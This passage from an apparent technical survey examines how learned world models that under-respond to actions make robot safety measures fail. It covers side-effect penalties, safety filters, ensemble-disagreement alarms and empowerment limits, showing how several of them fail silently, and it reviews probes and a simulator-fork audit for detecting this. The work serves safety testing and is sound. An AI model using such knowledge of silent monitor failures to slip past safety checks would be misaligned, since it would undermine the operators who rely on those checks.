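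*Counterfactual World Models* assumes instead that a hidden disturbance shifts the outcome by about the same amount whatever the agent does, as a steady current does to a boat. The estimate is then

outcome under a′ = observed outcome + F(s, a′) − F(s, a)

On four simulated tasks, this explained 86% to 96% of the variation in the true alternative outcomes, compared with 38% to 46% for the same world models without the observed outcome.

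This method depends entirely on the model's response to the action. If F ignores actions, the last two terms cancel and the estimate is the observed outcome. The paper tested copying the observed outcome as a baseline, which explained only 7% to 44% of the variation on the four tasks. In an accident investigation, such a model would always predict that a broken vase would have broken anyway, which would clear the robot of blame.

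The assumption also fails for some sudden contacts. In a task where a pusher may or may not hit a block, the method's predictions of the block's velocity were worse than predictions that ignored the observed outcome, even when the method used exact averages from the simulator. A robot knocking over a vase is this kind of contact, so the method may be least reliable for the accidents that investigators most want to explain.

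### Which safety measures need this knowledge?

Many safety measures need only the probability of each outcome under each action. Others need to know which outcomes belong to the same episode.

| Safety measure | Are the probabilities for each action enough? |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation | Yes, because it compares averages |
| Safety filter using average predicted safety | Yes |
| Empowerment | Yes |
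| Path test for incentives | Yes, if they are used only to find the arrows |
| Path-specific objective, one step | Yes |
| Path-specific objective, several steps | Not in general |
| Limit on how often an action makes things worse | Not in general |
| Deciding whether an action caused a past accident | Not in general |

Whether relative reachability distinguishes the matched world from the mirrored one depends on how the designer handles chance. Suppose passing on the left is the baseline and the robot passes on the right. If the robot averages reachability over the possible outcomes before comparing the two actions, the penalty is zero in both worlds. If it compares the outcomes episode by episode and then averages, the penalty is zero in the matched world and 0.25 in the mirrored one. A planner that draws the two outcomes independently gets 0.125, which is wrong in both worlds.

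## Do low prediction error, good performance or model uncertainty reveal the fault?

Developers usually judge a world model by its prediction error, the consistency of its predictions, the agreement among several copies, or the success of the agent that uses it. Each can catch some models that ignore actions, but none rules out the fault.

### Two kinds of prediction error

In the vase table near the start, two models had the same error although only one of them separated the actions. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured how much this matters in trained models. They restarted a simulator from the same state, ran several action sequences and compared the true outcomes z_j with the predictions p_j. With a bar for the average over all K sequences, the error splits exactly in two:

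(1/K) Σ_j ‖p_j − z_j‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ_j ‖(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)‖²

The term ‖p̄ − z̄‖² is the *shared error*, which is the same for every action. The remainder is the *response error*, the error in how the outcomes differ. The shared error cancels in a penalty on the distance between two predicted outcomes, so only the response error affects the penalty.

Min and colleagues tested four types of model on four simulated tasks, with 300 action sequences from each of 256 starting states per task. The shared error was larger than the response error in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, replacing the predicted responses with the true ones improved the choice of actions more than removing the shared error did, even though it left more total error. In a separate test with LeWM, removing the shared error helped more on two tasks, so the response error is not always the one that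 matters more for planning.

Squared error can also reward a model for understating effects. Let g be the size of the predicted responses relative to the true ones, and c the cosine similarity between them. The response error, relative to the size of the true responses, is

1 + g² − 2gc

If c is positive, the error is lowest when g equals c. With c at 0.25, full-size responses have an error of 1.5, no response has an error of 1, and quarter-size responses have an error of 0.94. A model that predicts the direction of an effect poorly therefore lowers its loss by shrinking the predicted effect. On Push-T, further training with squared error reduced the responses from 71% of their true size to 25%, measured 20 model steps ahead, and did not clearly improve their direction. A distance penalty would shrink by roughly the same factor.

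In an extreme case, Min and colleagues also removed the part of LeWM's training that stops its latent states from bunching together. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but planning success fell on every task. When nearly all observations have the same latent state, the next state is easy to predict, but every action appears to lead to the same outcome.

Researchers knew before these models existed that prediction error is a weak guide to control. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues described the problem as *objective mismatch*, where a model trained to predict the next step well may still be poor for choosing actions. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) found a similar mismatch for predicted rewards. Five sizes of one model had reward errors between 0.03 and 0.09 on a simulated running task, but the agent's return fell as the error in the predicted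 effects of actions grew. The largest model had nearly the lowest reward error, but it predicted the effects of actions worst and its planning performance collapsed. These results are a reason for caution, but five related models and one task are too few to establish a general rule.

In such cases, a model can respond to actions too strongly instead of too weakly. In three LeWM models that Vakalis tested on the same task, the predicted effect on the runner's speed was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, and its direction was almost unrelated to that of the true effect. The predicted overall change in the latent state still looked right, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the true change.

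### Predictions that match what happened

Some robot models predict both the robot's next actions and what its camera will see. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao et al., 2026) scored two of them by how closely the predicted scene matched what the camera recorded after the robot acted. Successful runs usually scored higher. A classifier that used only this score to separate successful from failed runs had an AUC of 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures somewhat overstate how well the score works, because they cover only the tasks in which successful runs scored higher on average.

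In other tasks, such as turning on a tap, the failed runs scored higher. The robot stalled and the scene stopped changing, so a nearly static prediction was accurate. Ruan and colleagues call this *background collapse*. A model that always predicts an unchanged scene would also score highly whenever little moves, even if other actions would have changed the scene.

Ruan and colleagues also tried a version that needs no camera check. The robot samples several plans with their predicted futures and picks the plan whose future is closest to the average. This raised the success rate from 66.6% to 67.3% on one benchmark and from 90.2% to 93.0% on the other. But if the predictions ignored the actions, every plan would have the same predicted future, so agreement would be perfect and the choice of plan would be arbitrary.

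### When do several models disagree?

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Developers treat disagreement among its members as a sign of uncertainty, as the UNISafe filter does. A very simple vase model shows when this works. Suppose each member predicts

chance of breakage = k + w × a

where a is 0 for waiting and 1 for the short cut, and training adjusts the weights k and w. If the recordings contain only waiting, w has no effect on the loss and stays at its random starting value. Three members that started with w at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 all learn that waiting is harmless, but they predict breakage chances of 10%, 40% and 80% for the short cut. Their disagreement correctly marks it as an untried action.

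*Weight decay* is a common training setting that pulls weights towards zero unless the data hold them in place. With this setting, w shrinks to zero in all three members, so they agree that the short cut is harmless. They also agree with a hidden confounder, such as the colleague who moved the vase before every recorded short cut, because they all learn from the same misleading recordings.

In tests on larger models, disagreement among predictors tracked prediction error only under some conditions. Vakalis compared the two for five predictors that shared an image encoder. The rank correlation was 0.678 when a policy trained for the task chose the actions, but only 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random.

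Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three predictors on Push-T and converted their latent predictions into block positions to measure the error in pixels. The table shows how error and disagreement changed when they altered the actions or the environment.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar actions, after 10 steps | 2.6 times | 1.2 times |
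| Slippery floor | 2.8 times | 0.77 times |
| Different lighting | Physics unchanged | 1.13 times |

An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of runs on the slippery floor, less than its 5% false-alarm rate on the normal floor.

The predictors received three frames, which show how the block has been moving, but they made almost no use of that motion. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, the error changed by only a few per cent. Because all the predictors missed the same information, it did not make their predictions disagree. They were insensitive to motion rather than actions, but the same argument applies to an ensemble whose members all ignore the action. The ensemble was small and had only about 5% of the original model's training steps, though the original model also neglected the block's motion.

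Disagreement is more useful close to familiar data. Khan and Šiljak found that its rank correlation with error was 0.56 one step ahead on the normal task and fell to 0.22 by step 15. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can shrink during long predictions, as these drift towards well-covered latent states. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a much stronger relationship between disagreement and error in a robot dynamics model, with a correlation of 0.995 from 20 independent measurements, after allowing for commanded speed and the difficulty of each run.

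In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues trained an agent that discarded imagined runs with unusually high disagreement and earned a bonus for exploring where disagreement was high. In simulated driving, its reward was 476, against 375 for DreamerV3, the model it builds on. Its crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 against 2,449, roughly in line with the longer distance it drove. The exploration bonus may explain part of the gain in reward, because it leads the agent to try actions missing from its recordings.

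### Can an agent succeed without knowing what its actions do?

A defender of these safety measures could argue that no agent does well at many different tasks without learning the effects of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this. Their agent receives goals with up to n steps, including either-or goals. On every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can set the agent's goals and watch its choices can then work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

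√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose somebody replaces the vase after every run. Before making n short cuts, the robot must commit to one of two goals, either that at most k of them break a vase or that more than k do. A robot that knows what the short cut does will always choose "more than k". One that gives every action a 2% chance of breakage will usually choose "at most k" and fail. We can infer the probability a robot acts on from the value of k at which it changes its choice. An agent that ignored actions entirely could not meet the theorem's conditions.

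Those conditions are demanding:

- The world has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its rules never change.
- The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.
- The agent can get from every state to every other state.
- The goals need more than one step. With immediate goals only, even a perfect agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

The third condition excludes irreversible harm. The original vase room does not qualify, because a broken vase stays broken.

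Later work relaxes some of the other conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and cannot see the full state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. This fits an experiment by Richens and colleagues in a 20-state world, where the recovered probabilities were accurate on average even though the agents failed some goals completely.

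The agent can still miss outcomes that rarely follow an action. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of breaking a vase, n is 50 and δ is 0.1. The formula allows an error of 3 percentage points, so the agent could treat the breakage as impossible. Rarely taking an action does not cause the same problem, as long as the goals test that action.

### Success at what, and with which model?

A robot's reliable delivery of boxes doesn't show that it can predict whether its actions will break vases. As Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent makes distinctions that its goals never test. To get evidence about vases, testers would have to set goals that depend on whether vases break.

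In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. They prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. In a simulated maze, their agent reached a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but often looped when sent to a pen and paper placed at uncertified ones. To certify a transition, the tester needs a good estimate of its true probability, which may be hard to get for a dangerous action.

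Even a theorem that covered vases would apply only to the knowledge reflected in the agent's own choices, and a safety filter or penalty may use a different model. If engineers trained the robot by trial and error in a simulator but trained its filter on recordings of an expert, the robot's success would be no evidence about the filter. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a world model from the capable agent and using that for safety. The agent's success would then be evidence about the safety model, but only for effects that the agent's goals had tested.

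Richens and Everitt (2024) had earlier proved, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment. But they assume that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, as when a program labels an image. The theorem therefore does not cover a robot that moves objects to earn its reward. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

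The 2024 theorem also covers only the variables that influence the agent's utility, so it usually doesn't cover side effects. The vase, for example, does not influence the box-carrying robot's reward, so the robot could adapt to every change that matters for its task without learning anything about vases.

Task success can even improve because a safety measure has failed, since a penalty that is always zero never slows the robot down.

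### Can a small error reverse the right choice?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model *exploitable* if it ranks one policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that when an agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or assigns them all the same value. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem.

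Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.5 for taking the short cut and a penalty of 1 for breaking a vase. The true value of waiting is 0 and that of the short cut is −0.5. With a response fraction of 0.1, the model's estimates are −0.018 for waiting and 0.382 for the short cut, so the robot takes the short cut. The model ranks the two actions in the wrong order for any response fraction below 0.5.

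A model that ignores actions completely can fall under the theorem's exception. If rewards depend only on the state, such a model predicts the same states, and so the same total reward, for every policy. It therefore never ranks the wrong policy higher. In the example above, however, the short cut itself earns a reward, so even a model that ignores actions completely ranks the policies in the wrong order.

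The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious reversal becomes possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, reversals of up to ε are tolerable, and D is the model's largest error in probability for any state and action, the *safe horizon* in steps is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/D)] / 2

For the fully insensitive vase model, D is 0.98, and with ε at 0.1 the safe horizon is 1.1 steps. For a model with a response fraction of 0.9, D is 0.098 and the horizon is only 1.7 steps, although the model's mean squared error on the recordings is 0.000196. The horizon depends on the worst action, while the short cut has a weight of only 2% in the training error. The horizon is a worst-case guarantee, so a particular robot may be able to plan much further without a reversal.

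### Silent and visible failures

A failure is *silent* if the safety measure indicates low risk, and *visible* if it produces an error or stops the agent from working. When a model ignores actions, whether the failure is silent or visible mostly depends on whether the safety measure treats a reading of zero as a pass.

| Rule | Result with a fully insensitive model | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the difference between two outcomes | The difference is zero | Silent |
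| A person's empowerment must not fall | It is zero before and after | Silent |
| A person's empowerment must exceed a fixed minimum | No action can satisfy the rule | Visible |
| Divide one predicted effect by another | Zero divided by zero | Visible, if the program reports it |
| Predicted safety must exceed a threshold | All actions in a state pass, or all fail | Silent if they pass, visible if they fail |
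| Warn if the action has a path to a delicate variable | The model supplies no path | Silent |
| Ensemble disagreement must stay below a limit | There may be no disagreement | Silent |

Small programming choices can move a rule from one group to the other. For example, programmers often add a tiny constant, such as 0.001, to a denominator to prevent division by zero. The undefined ratio 0/0 then becomes 0/0.001, so the penalty is zero and the warning disappears.

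Partial faults are harder to detect than complete ones, because a ratio can still be defined and a low minimum can still be met. If the model ignores actions in only a few states, even a well-chosen minimum will stop the robot only when it evaluates one of those states. An operator annoyed by these stops might lower the minimum to zero, and then this failure would also give no warning.

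## How can action sensitivity be tested?

An *action-sensitivity probe* changes the action, holds the state fixed and measures how far the prediction moves. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that such tests get much less attention than the quality of a model's output. Some probes need only the model and its recordings. They are easy to run, but they can't show whether the model's response is correct. To check that, a tester has to know what the other action would have done, which usually means restarting a simulator from the same state.

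### Shuffled, random and zeroed actions

The simplest probe gives the model the wrong actions and checks whether its predictions get worse. *Genie* (2024), which introduced a model that generates playable scenes from video, turned this into a score for controllability. The score uses the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures in decibels how closely a generated image matches the real one:

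ΔPSNR = PSNR(x, x̂) − PSNR(x, x̂′)

Here x is the real frame, x̂ is the frame the model generates from actions inferred from the real clip, and x̂′ is the frame it generates from random actions. A difference of 1 decibel means the random actions raised the squared pixel error by about 26%.

A model with better image quality can have a lower score. In *Inter-environmental world modeling for continuous and compositional dynamics* (2025), Genie's images were slightly closer to the real ones than those of the paper's own model (21.16 against 20.82 decibels), but its ΔPSNR was lower (0.78 against 1.13). The score also depends on the training data. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) reports a ΔPSNR of 1.89 for a model trained on varied play by trained agents, and 0.70 for one trained on random play. Researchers still use the score, though *Causally Debiased Latent Action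 Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) adds tests with zeroed and deliberately chosen actions.

ΔPSNR can miss a small but important effect. If getting the vase wrong raises the pixel error by 0.1%, the score changes by only 0.004 decibels. The score can also be high even if the model has learned nothing about what the actions do, because random action sequences may make the images break down.

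Shuffling replaces each recorded action with one from another recording, but this test fails when the actions vary little. In the vase data, 98% of the actions are waiting, so about 96% of the shuffled steps would keep the same action. Gan and colleagues, working in Minecraft, set the actions to zero instead. This avoids the problem, but zero doesn't always mean "do nothing". Engineers often rescale actions so that their average is zero, and a zero input then means the average action.

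Many video models start from random noise and generate a different future each time, even for the same action. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (Apon, Hasan and Rahman, 2026) therefore measures how much the images change when the model is given another clip's actions, and divides that by how much they change with a new random seed. Four navigation models scored between 1.84 and 2.54 on outdoor recordings, so swapping the actions changed their images more than changing the seed did. One of the four scored only 1.10 and 0.90 on two other datasets. A ratio near 1 may mean that the model responds weakly to actions or that its images vary a lot with the seed.

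### Did the model receive the right action?

A mistake in the test code can also look like a fault in the model. Apon and colleagues examined Navigation World Models (NWM), which predict what a moving robot's camera will see. The released testing code prepared the actions differently from the training code. After the first prediction it used the wrong reference frame, left out a constant and sometimes shifted a turn by a full circle. Correcting all three without retraining the model cut its average image error by 42%.

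Another test measured how well the model matched futures to actions. For each of 50 clips, the model generated one future from the clip's own actions and four from the actions of other runs. The own-action future came closest to the real image in 15 clips with the faulty inputs and in 40 with the corrected ones, compared with 10 expected from guessing. A tester who trusted the released code could have concluded that the model barely distinguished between actions.

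The faulty and correct inputs produced matching first predictions, so a one-step check would have missed the problem. Restoring only the missing constant made the error larger. Low error doesn't prove that the inputs are right either. With a separate driving model, doubling the commanded distance lowered the error on 12 clips.

### A model trained without actions

Another probe trains a second model that never receives the action:

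gain = error of the model without actions − error of the model with actions

If both models are optimal and the error is log loss, this gain equals the conditional mutual information calculated earlier, which was 0.141 bits per step for the vase.

*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (Subramanian, 2026) trained four such pairs of small joint-embedding models on a simulated soft object. After ten predicted steps, the model with actions had lower error in two pairs and higher error in the other two.

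A result like this may occur because the data give little reason to use the action, because the model failed to use it, or because random differences between two training runs hid a small gain. A clear gain isn't conclusive either, since the model may use everyday actions well and ignore a rare dangerous one. The comparison is more useful as a test of the data than of a finished model.

### Recovering the action from the prediction

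Inverse models, which infer an action from its outcome, help to estimate empowerment and can also test action sensitivity. Testers train one on real recordings, run it on the world model's predictions and compare its estimates with the actions the world model received. If the predictions ignore the action, the estimates should be no better than guesses.

*MultiWorld* (2026) uses this probe on generated game and robot videos. For games, the score is the share of actions the inverse model identifies correctly. For robots, it is 100 × (1 − mean squared error), which is hard to interpret without a baseline because an inverse model that always predicts the average command would score 95 if the commands had a variance of 0.05.

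False alarms have two main causes. Different actions can lead to similar images, as *No Gaussian Required* (2026) points out, and then no inverse model could tell the actions apart. The inverse model may also react to flaws unrelated to the action. In *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training* (2025), retouching only the cracks on a Minecraft tree trunk made the inverse model predict the wrong action. The inverse model therefore needs testing first. Apon and colleagues' inverse model failed their check on forward motion, so they treated its results as exploratory.

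A false pass can occur when the current observation is enough to predict the action. If an expert always reaches for the cup when it is in a certain position, an inverse model can infer the action without using the predicted outcome. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) describes a common control, which shuffles the pairing between features and actions and checks that the score collapses. But shuffling also breaks the link between the expert's habits and the actions, so the score would collapse even if the inverse model had relied entirely on those habits. Choosing the test actions at random removes this problem.

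A second kind of false pass can occur when a predictor encodes the action in a part of the latent state that real observations never use, as Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*. An inverse model trained on predictions could then recover the action even though nothing in the predicted scene has changed. The size of the predicted change can also be wrong. According to *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), the latent state may encode the action in the direction of a change rather than its size, but a side-effect penalty depends on the size.

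The inverse model can infer the command from the robot's arm alone, so a world model would get a perfect score even if it moved the arm correctly but left standing a vase that the arm should have knocked over. This may be the most serious kind of false pass for safety.

The probe does catch one fault that prediction error in latent space misses. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) considers an encoder that gives two different outcomes the same latent state. A forward model can then predict that state perfectly. An inverse model can do no better than guess the average of the two actions, so its squared error is at least

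p(1 − p)‖a₁ − a₂‖²

where p is the share of cases with action a₁. Suppose the encoder gives an intact and a broken vase the same latent state. With waiting coded as 0 and the short cut as 1, the inverse error is at least 0.0196 on the recorded data, and 0.25 if the tester uses both actions equally often.

### Derivatives and the spread of predictions

When actions vary continuously, as motor commands do, a tester can measure how much the prediction changes per unit of change in the action. *ΔWAM* (2026) estimates this derivative with a small change δ:

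[F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a)] / ‖δ‖

Both predictions use matched generation conditions, which helps keep random variation from being mistaken for an effect of the action. The result describes how the model responds to the action, which may differ from how the environment would respond.

The derivative of the prediction with respect to the action is easy to confuse with the derivative of the prediction error. If the model predicts the recorded outcome exactly, the error is at its minimum at the recorded action, so the error's derivative there is zero no matter how strongly the prediction responds to the action. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) therefore warns against treating a small error gradient as a sign that the model is insensitive to actions.

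Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate derivatives. *BlinkMimic* (2026) gives an example in which the learned function equals the true one plus ε sin(z/ε²), where z is the input. The prediction is off by at most ε, but the derivative can be off by as much as 1/ε. When ε is 0.01, those maximum errors are 0.01 and 100.

Derivatives can also miss sudden effects. If the arm passes ten centimetres from the vase, shifting its path by a millimetre changes nothing, so the derivative is correctly zero even though a larger shift would break the vase.

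Strohm and colleagues measure the response over a wider range. From each of many recorded states, they predict the outcomes of 32 random actions and compute

spread/motion = variance of the predictions / mean squared distance from the current latent state

LeWM, the small joint-embedding model described earlier, scored 0.00038 on a task with several small objects and succeeded in 3 of 1,200 planning attempts. On Push-T it scored 0.67 and planned well. Among 28 trained configurations, all those scoring below about 0.05 failed to plan. Above that, success ranged from 1% to 83%, so in these tests a good score was necessary for successful planning but not sufficient.

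The threshold is too lenient for a safety measure that depends on the size of an effect. Suppose the latent state is just the chance that the vase is broken, and the probe tests waiting and the short cut equally often. A perfect model scores 0.5. A model with a response fraction of 0.1 predicts only a tenth of the effect but still scores 0.35, far above the threshold. Shrinking the response also shrinks the predicted motion, so the ratio falls much less than the response does. The score drops below the threshold only when the response fraction is close to 0.01.

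### The simulator-fork audit

None of these probes shows what the other action would have done. Subramanian found this out by copying, or *forking*, a simulator's complete state and giving each copy a different action.

The simulator contained a soft disk or bar made of particles. Each action applied a force around a chosen point. The model received 64 × 64 images of the object's density and velocity, with each value rounded to one of 256 levels. An encoder compressed each image into 128 numbers, and a predictor used those numbers and the action to predict the next encoding.

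At each of 3,000 moments from 200 test episodes, one copy of the simulator received the recorded action and another received an action from a different episode. Subramanian then followed the difference through the particles, the images, the encodings of those images and the model's predictions.

Many effects disappeared at the second stage. In 41.5% of the pairs, the particles had moved differently but the two images were identical. The typical difference in position was less than a thousandth of a pixel. When the second copy received the average action instead, 57.9% of the image pairs were identical. Waiting longer helped only a little, and about a third of the image pairs were still identical after five steps.

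Subramanian then took the 579 pairs with the largest image differences, a third of those remaining, and made two comparisons in each of two trained models. The first compared the change in the model's prediction with the change in the target, the encoding of the true outcome. The second held the action fixed and changed the current latent state by the same amount as the target had changed.

| Median over the 579 visible pairs | First model | Second model |
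|---|---|---|
| Change in the target | 0.000413 | 0.000135 |
| Change in the prediction | 0.00000214 | 0.00000304 |
| Change in prediction / change in target | 0.0051 | 0.0217 |
| The same ratio, adjusted for overall variation | 0.0027 | 0.0116 |
| Effect of the matched state change / effect of the action | 190 | 53 |

These are all squared distances. In ordinary distance, the predictions moved about 7% and 15% as far as the targets did. The matched change of state moved the predictions about 14 and 7 times as far as the change of action did.

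### Was the effect invisible or ignored?

A small response to a new action can come from different places, and the audit separates them.

If the two images are identical, the target is identical too, and a model that predicts no difference is correct. The engineers would then need a sharper camera, a longer delay before the comparison or another sensor, because retraining the predictor on the same images wouldn't help. If the images differ but their encodings don't, the encoder has lost the effect. In the 579 visible pairs, the effect was present in both the images and the encodings, so the predictor lost it.

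The predictors' weak response was specific to the action. They responded strongly to the matched change of state, and their outputs varied more overall than the targets did, so they were not giving nearly the same output for every input. The ratios of 190 and 53 may exaggerate the contrast, however, because the changes of state had random directions. These changes may have produced latent states unlike any real one, to which the predictor could overreact.

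Ordinary shuffling of the actions changed the prediction error by between −0.010% and +0.039% in four trained models, even at moments when the force had just changed and the current image could not reveal it. This test alone would have shown that something was wrong, but not whether the actions' effects were invisible or the models were ignoring the actions.

Only two models went through the full audit, both in a small two-dimensional world where strong damping quickly removed the effects of actions. Subramanian measured the size of each response but not its direction, so even the small responses that remained may have been in the wrong direction.

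### The action-perturbation metric

The score that Gaggar and colleagues use, described near the start, measures size and direction together. It compares the outcomes of two actions from the same state, whose true difference is Δ. The world model predicts its own difference, Δ̂. The metric is an average of ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖/‖Δ‖ that gives larger true effects more weight, which simplifies to

AP = Σ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖ / Σ‖Δ‖

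As before, a perfect response scores 0 and no response scores 1.

The team retrained the predictor of the world model TD-MPC2 on 100,000 steps from each of three datasets: the expert demonstrations, the noisy version mentioned earlier, and a dataset that covered the workspace in a uniform grid. They tested 34,400 action changes in each of two simulated tasks. The table shows the scores five steps ahead for changes of size 1, the largest they tried.

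| Training data | Pushing a cube | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 2.32 | 1.53 |
| Expert | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| Expert with added noise | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Best possible with this readout | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The second and third rows show the gains of about 16% and 48% from added noise. The last row is above zero because the team converted latent states into positions with a simple linear formula, which adds its own error.

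The ranking depends on how many steps ahead the models are tested. One step ahead in the pushing task, the model trained with noise scored 1.36 and the expert-trained model scored 0.79. Gaggar and colleagues suggest that the noisy data led the model to overestimate small effects. The uniform grid also did badly, so broad coverage alone wasn't enough. The researchers think its data were too sparse for the predictor to learn from.

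The metric requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. A real robot can't do this, because the cube, the lighting and the joints will never be exactly the same twice. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares predictions with real executions of the same actions. In one example, the model shows the robot picking up a piece of fruit, but the real robot fails. This comparison catches false predictions in the real world, but each execution shows the result of only one action. To measure a difference between actions, testers would need repeated runs from nearly identical starting positions.

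*WorldSimProbe* (2026) also uses a simulator, and changes one part of a robot's command by a small amount and by a larger one. A model has to match the size of the simulator's response to each change, not just react more to the larger one. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports that the best of six models scored 77.0 on this test, while the best score for how objects then behaved was 37.1. The two tests use different scales, but the low second score is a reason to check objects separately from the robot's arm.

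### Two scores that track planning success

*VIScore* combines three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

VIScore = erf(d / (2√2 σ)) × min(m / 82, 1) × (1 − p)

The first factor, *veracity*, compares the model's typical error σ with the error d that the task can tolerate. The function erf rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The second, *influence*, is an estimate m of the agent's empowerment, in units of 1.44 bits. This factor stops rising at 82 because empowerment above some level did little for planning. The third, *sobriety*, tests whether a planner can exploit the model's errors. The tester takes plans that an expert actually carried out and searches inside the model for a plan that seems to reach the same result more closely. The fraction of searches that succeed is p.

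The table gives rank correlations with planning success when models from different tasks are pooled.

| Models tested | VIScore | Empowerment alone |
|---|---|---|
| Models used to set the constants | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| New training runs | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Other types of world model | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| An unseen maze task | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Within a single task, empowerment alone did about as well as VIScore, but the same amount of empowerment doesn't mean the same thing in different tasks.

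A model that ignores actions gets a VIScore of zero, because its empowerment is zero. The other factors wouldn't reveal the fault. Sobriety would even be perfect, because the model predicts the same result for every plan, so the search can never find a better one.

VIScore failed on a task where a gripper has to pick up a cube. The models' empowerment was far above the cap, so influence was 1 for all of them, and VIScore had a slightly negative correlation with success. Success depended on whether the gripper closed on the cube, and none of the three factors measures sudden changes like this or like a vase breaking.

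*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measures action sensitivity using labels for the true outcome of each action sequence. Its metric, *counterfactual separability*, is the probability that two predicted futures with different true outcomes are further apart in latent space than two with the same true outcome. A model that ignores actions scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

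Across five types of world model, the correlation between this score and planning success was 0.94 for pushing a partly hidden object and 0.95 for a maze of similar-looking corridors. Zhou and Zhang leave their own model out of these figures because its training directly improves the score. With only five points, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to almost 1 for a correlation of 0.94. The labels came from the simulator. In the real world, testers would have to get them from object trackers, touch sensors or people.

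### A strong response can be wrong

The vase room shows what the different scores detect. The swapped model in the table predicts that waiting always breaks the vase and that taking the short cut never does. The probes try the two actions equally often.

| Model | Size of response | Spread/motion | Separability | Action-perturbation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Response fraction 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.9 |
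| Response fraction 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Fully insensitive | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Swapped | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The first three scores can't distinguish the swapped model from the perfect one. Two of them use only the model's own predictions, as does the probe by Nam and colleagues. Separability uses true outcomes, but only to check that predictions for different outcomes are further apart, not that each prediction is right. It also gives a perfect score to a model that predicts 1% of the effect. A planner that only ranks actions might still work with such a model, but a side-effect penalty would be a hundredth of its proper size.

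The action-perturbation score separates all five, but it combines errors that have different consequences for safety. If a model predicts the right kind of effect but at k times its true size, the score is |k − 1|. A model that triples every effect scores 2, the same as the swapped model and worse than one that ignores actions. Gaggar and colleagues found that most scores above 1 came from responses that were too large, typically by a factor of 2 to 5. A penalty based on a model that exaggerates effects would be too strict, whereas one based on the insensitive model would allow everything. Testers should therefore report the size and direction of the response alongside the score.

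### Testing the safety measure itself

The closest published precedent for a safety test comes from simulators that language models write as ordinary programs. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz et al., 2026) describes a program that reproduced a loan office's records perfectly. Every applicant in the records had taken one day to fill in a form, and the program assumed one day for everybody. It still allowed a day when simulating an applicant who finished in a second.

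The tool Vouch runs two general tests before accepting an answer. An *input-use* test changes something in the records that mattered and checks that the output changes. A *no-op* test changes something that never happened and checks that the output stays the same. Passing the no-op test alone isn't enough, because a program that ignores its inputs would always pass it. Vouch also runs tests based on the written rules of the process.

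Of the 277 wrong answers in the main experiment, 207 passed a check of the programs against history and 5 passed Vouch, which still accepted 80% of all answers. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues caution that the two general tests show only that a program reacts, not that its answer is correct.

A similar test could work for safety measures that depend on a learned world model. The protocol below is an inference from the probes above, not a published standard. It uses actions that are certain to cause harm and actions that are certain to cause none, and checks both the model's predictions and the safety measure's output.

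| Safety measure | For the harmful action | For the harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| Side-effect penalty | The weighted penalty exceeds the task reward gained | The penalty stays close to zero |
| Safety filter | The filter rejects it and substitutes a safe action | The filter accepts it |
| Limit on a person's loss of control | The estimate falls by more than the tolerance | The estimate stays the same |
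| Path test for incentives | An arrow appears | No arrow appears |

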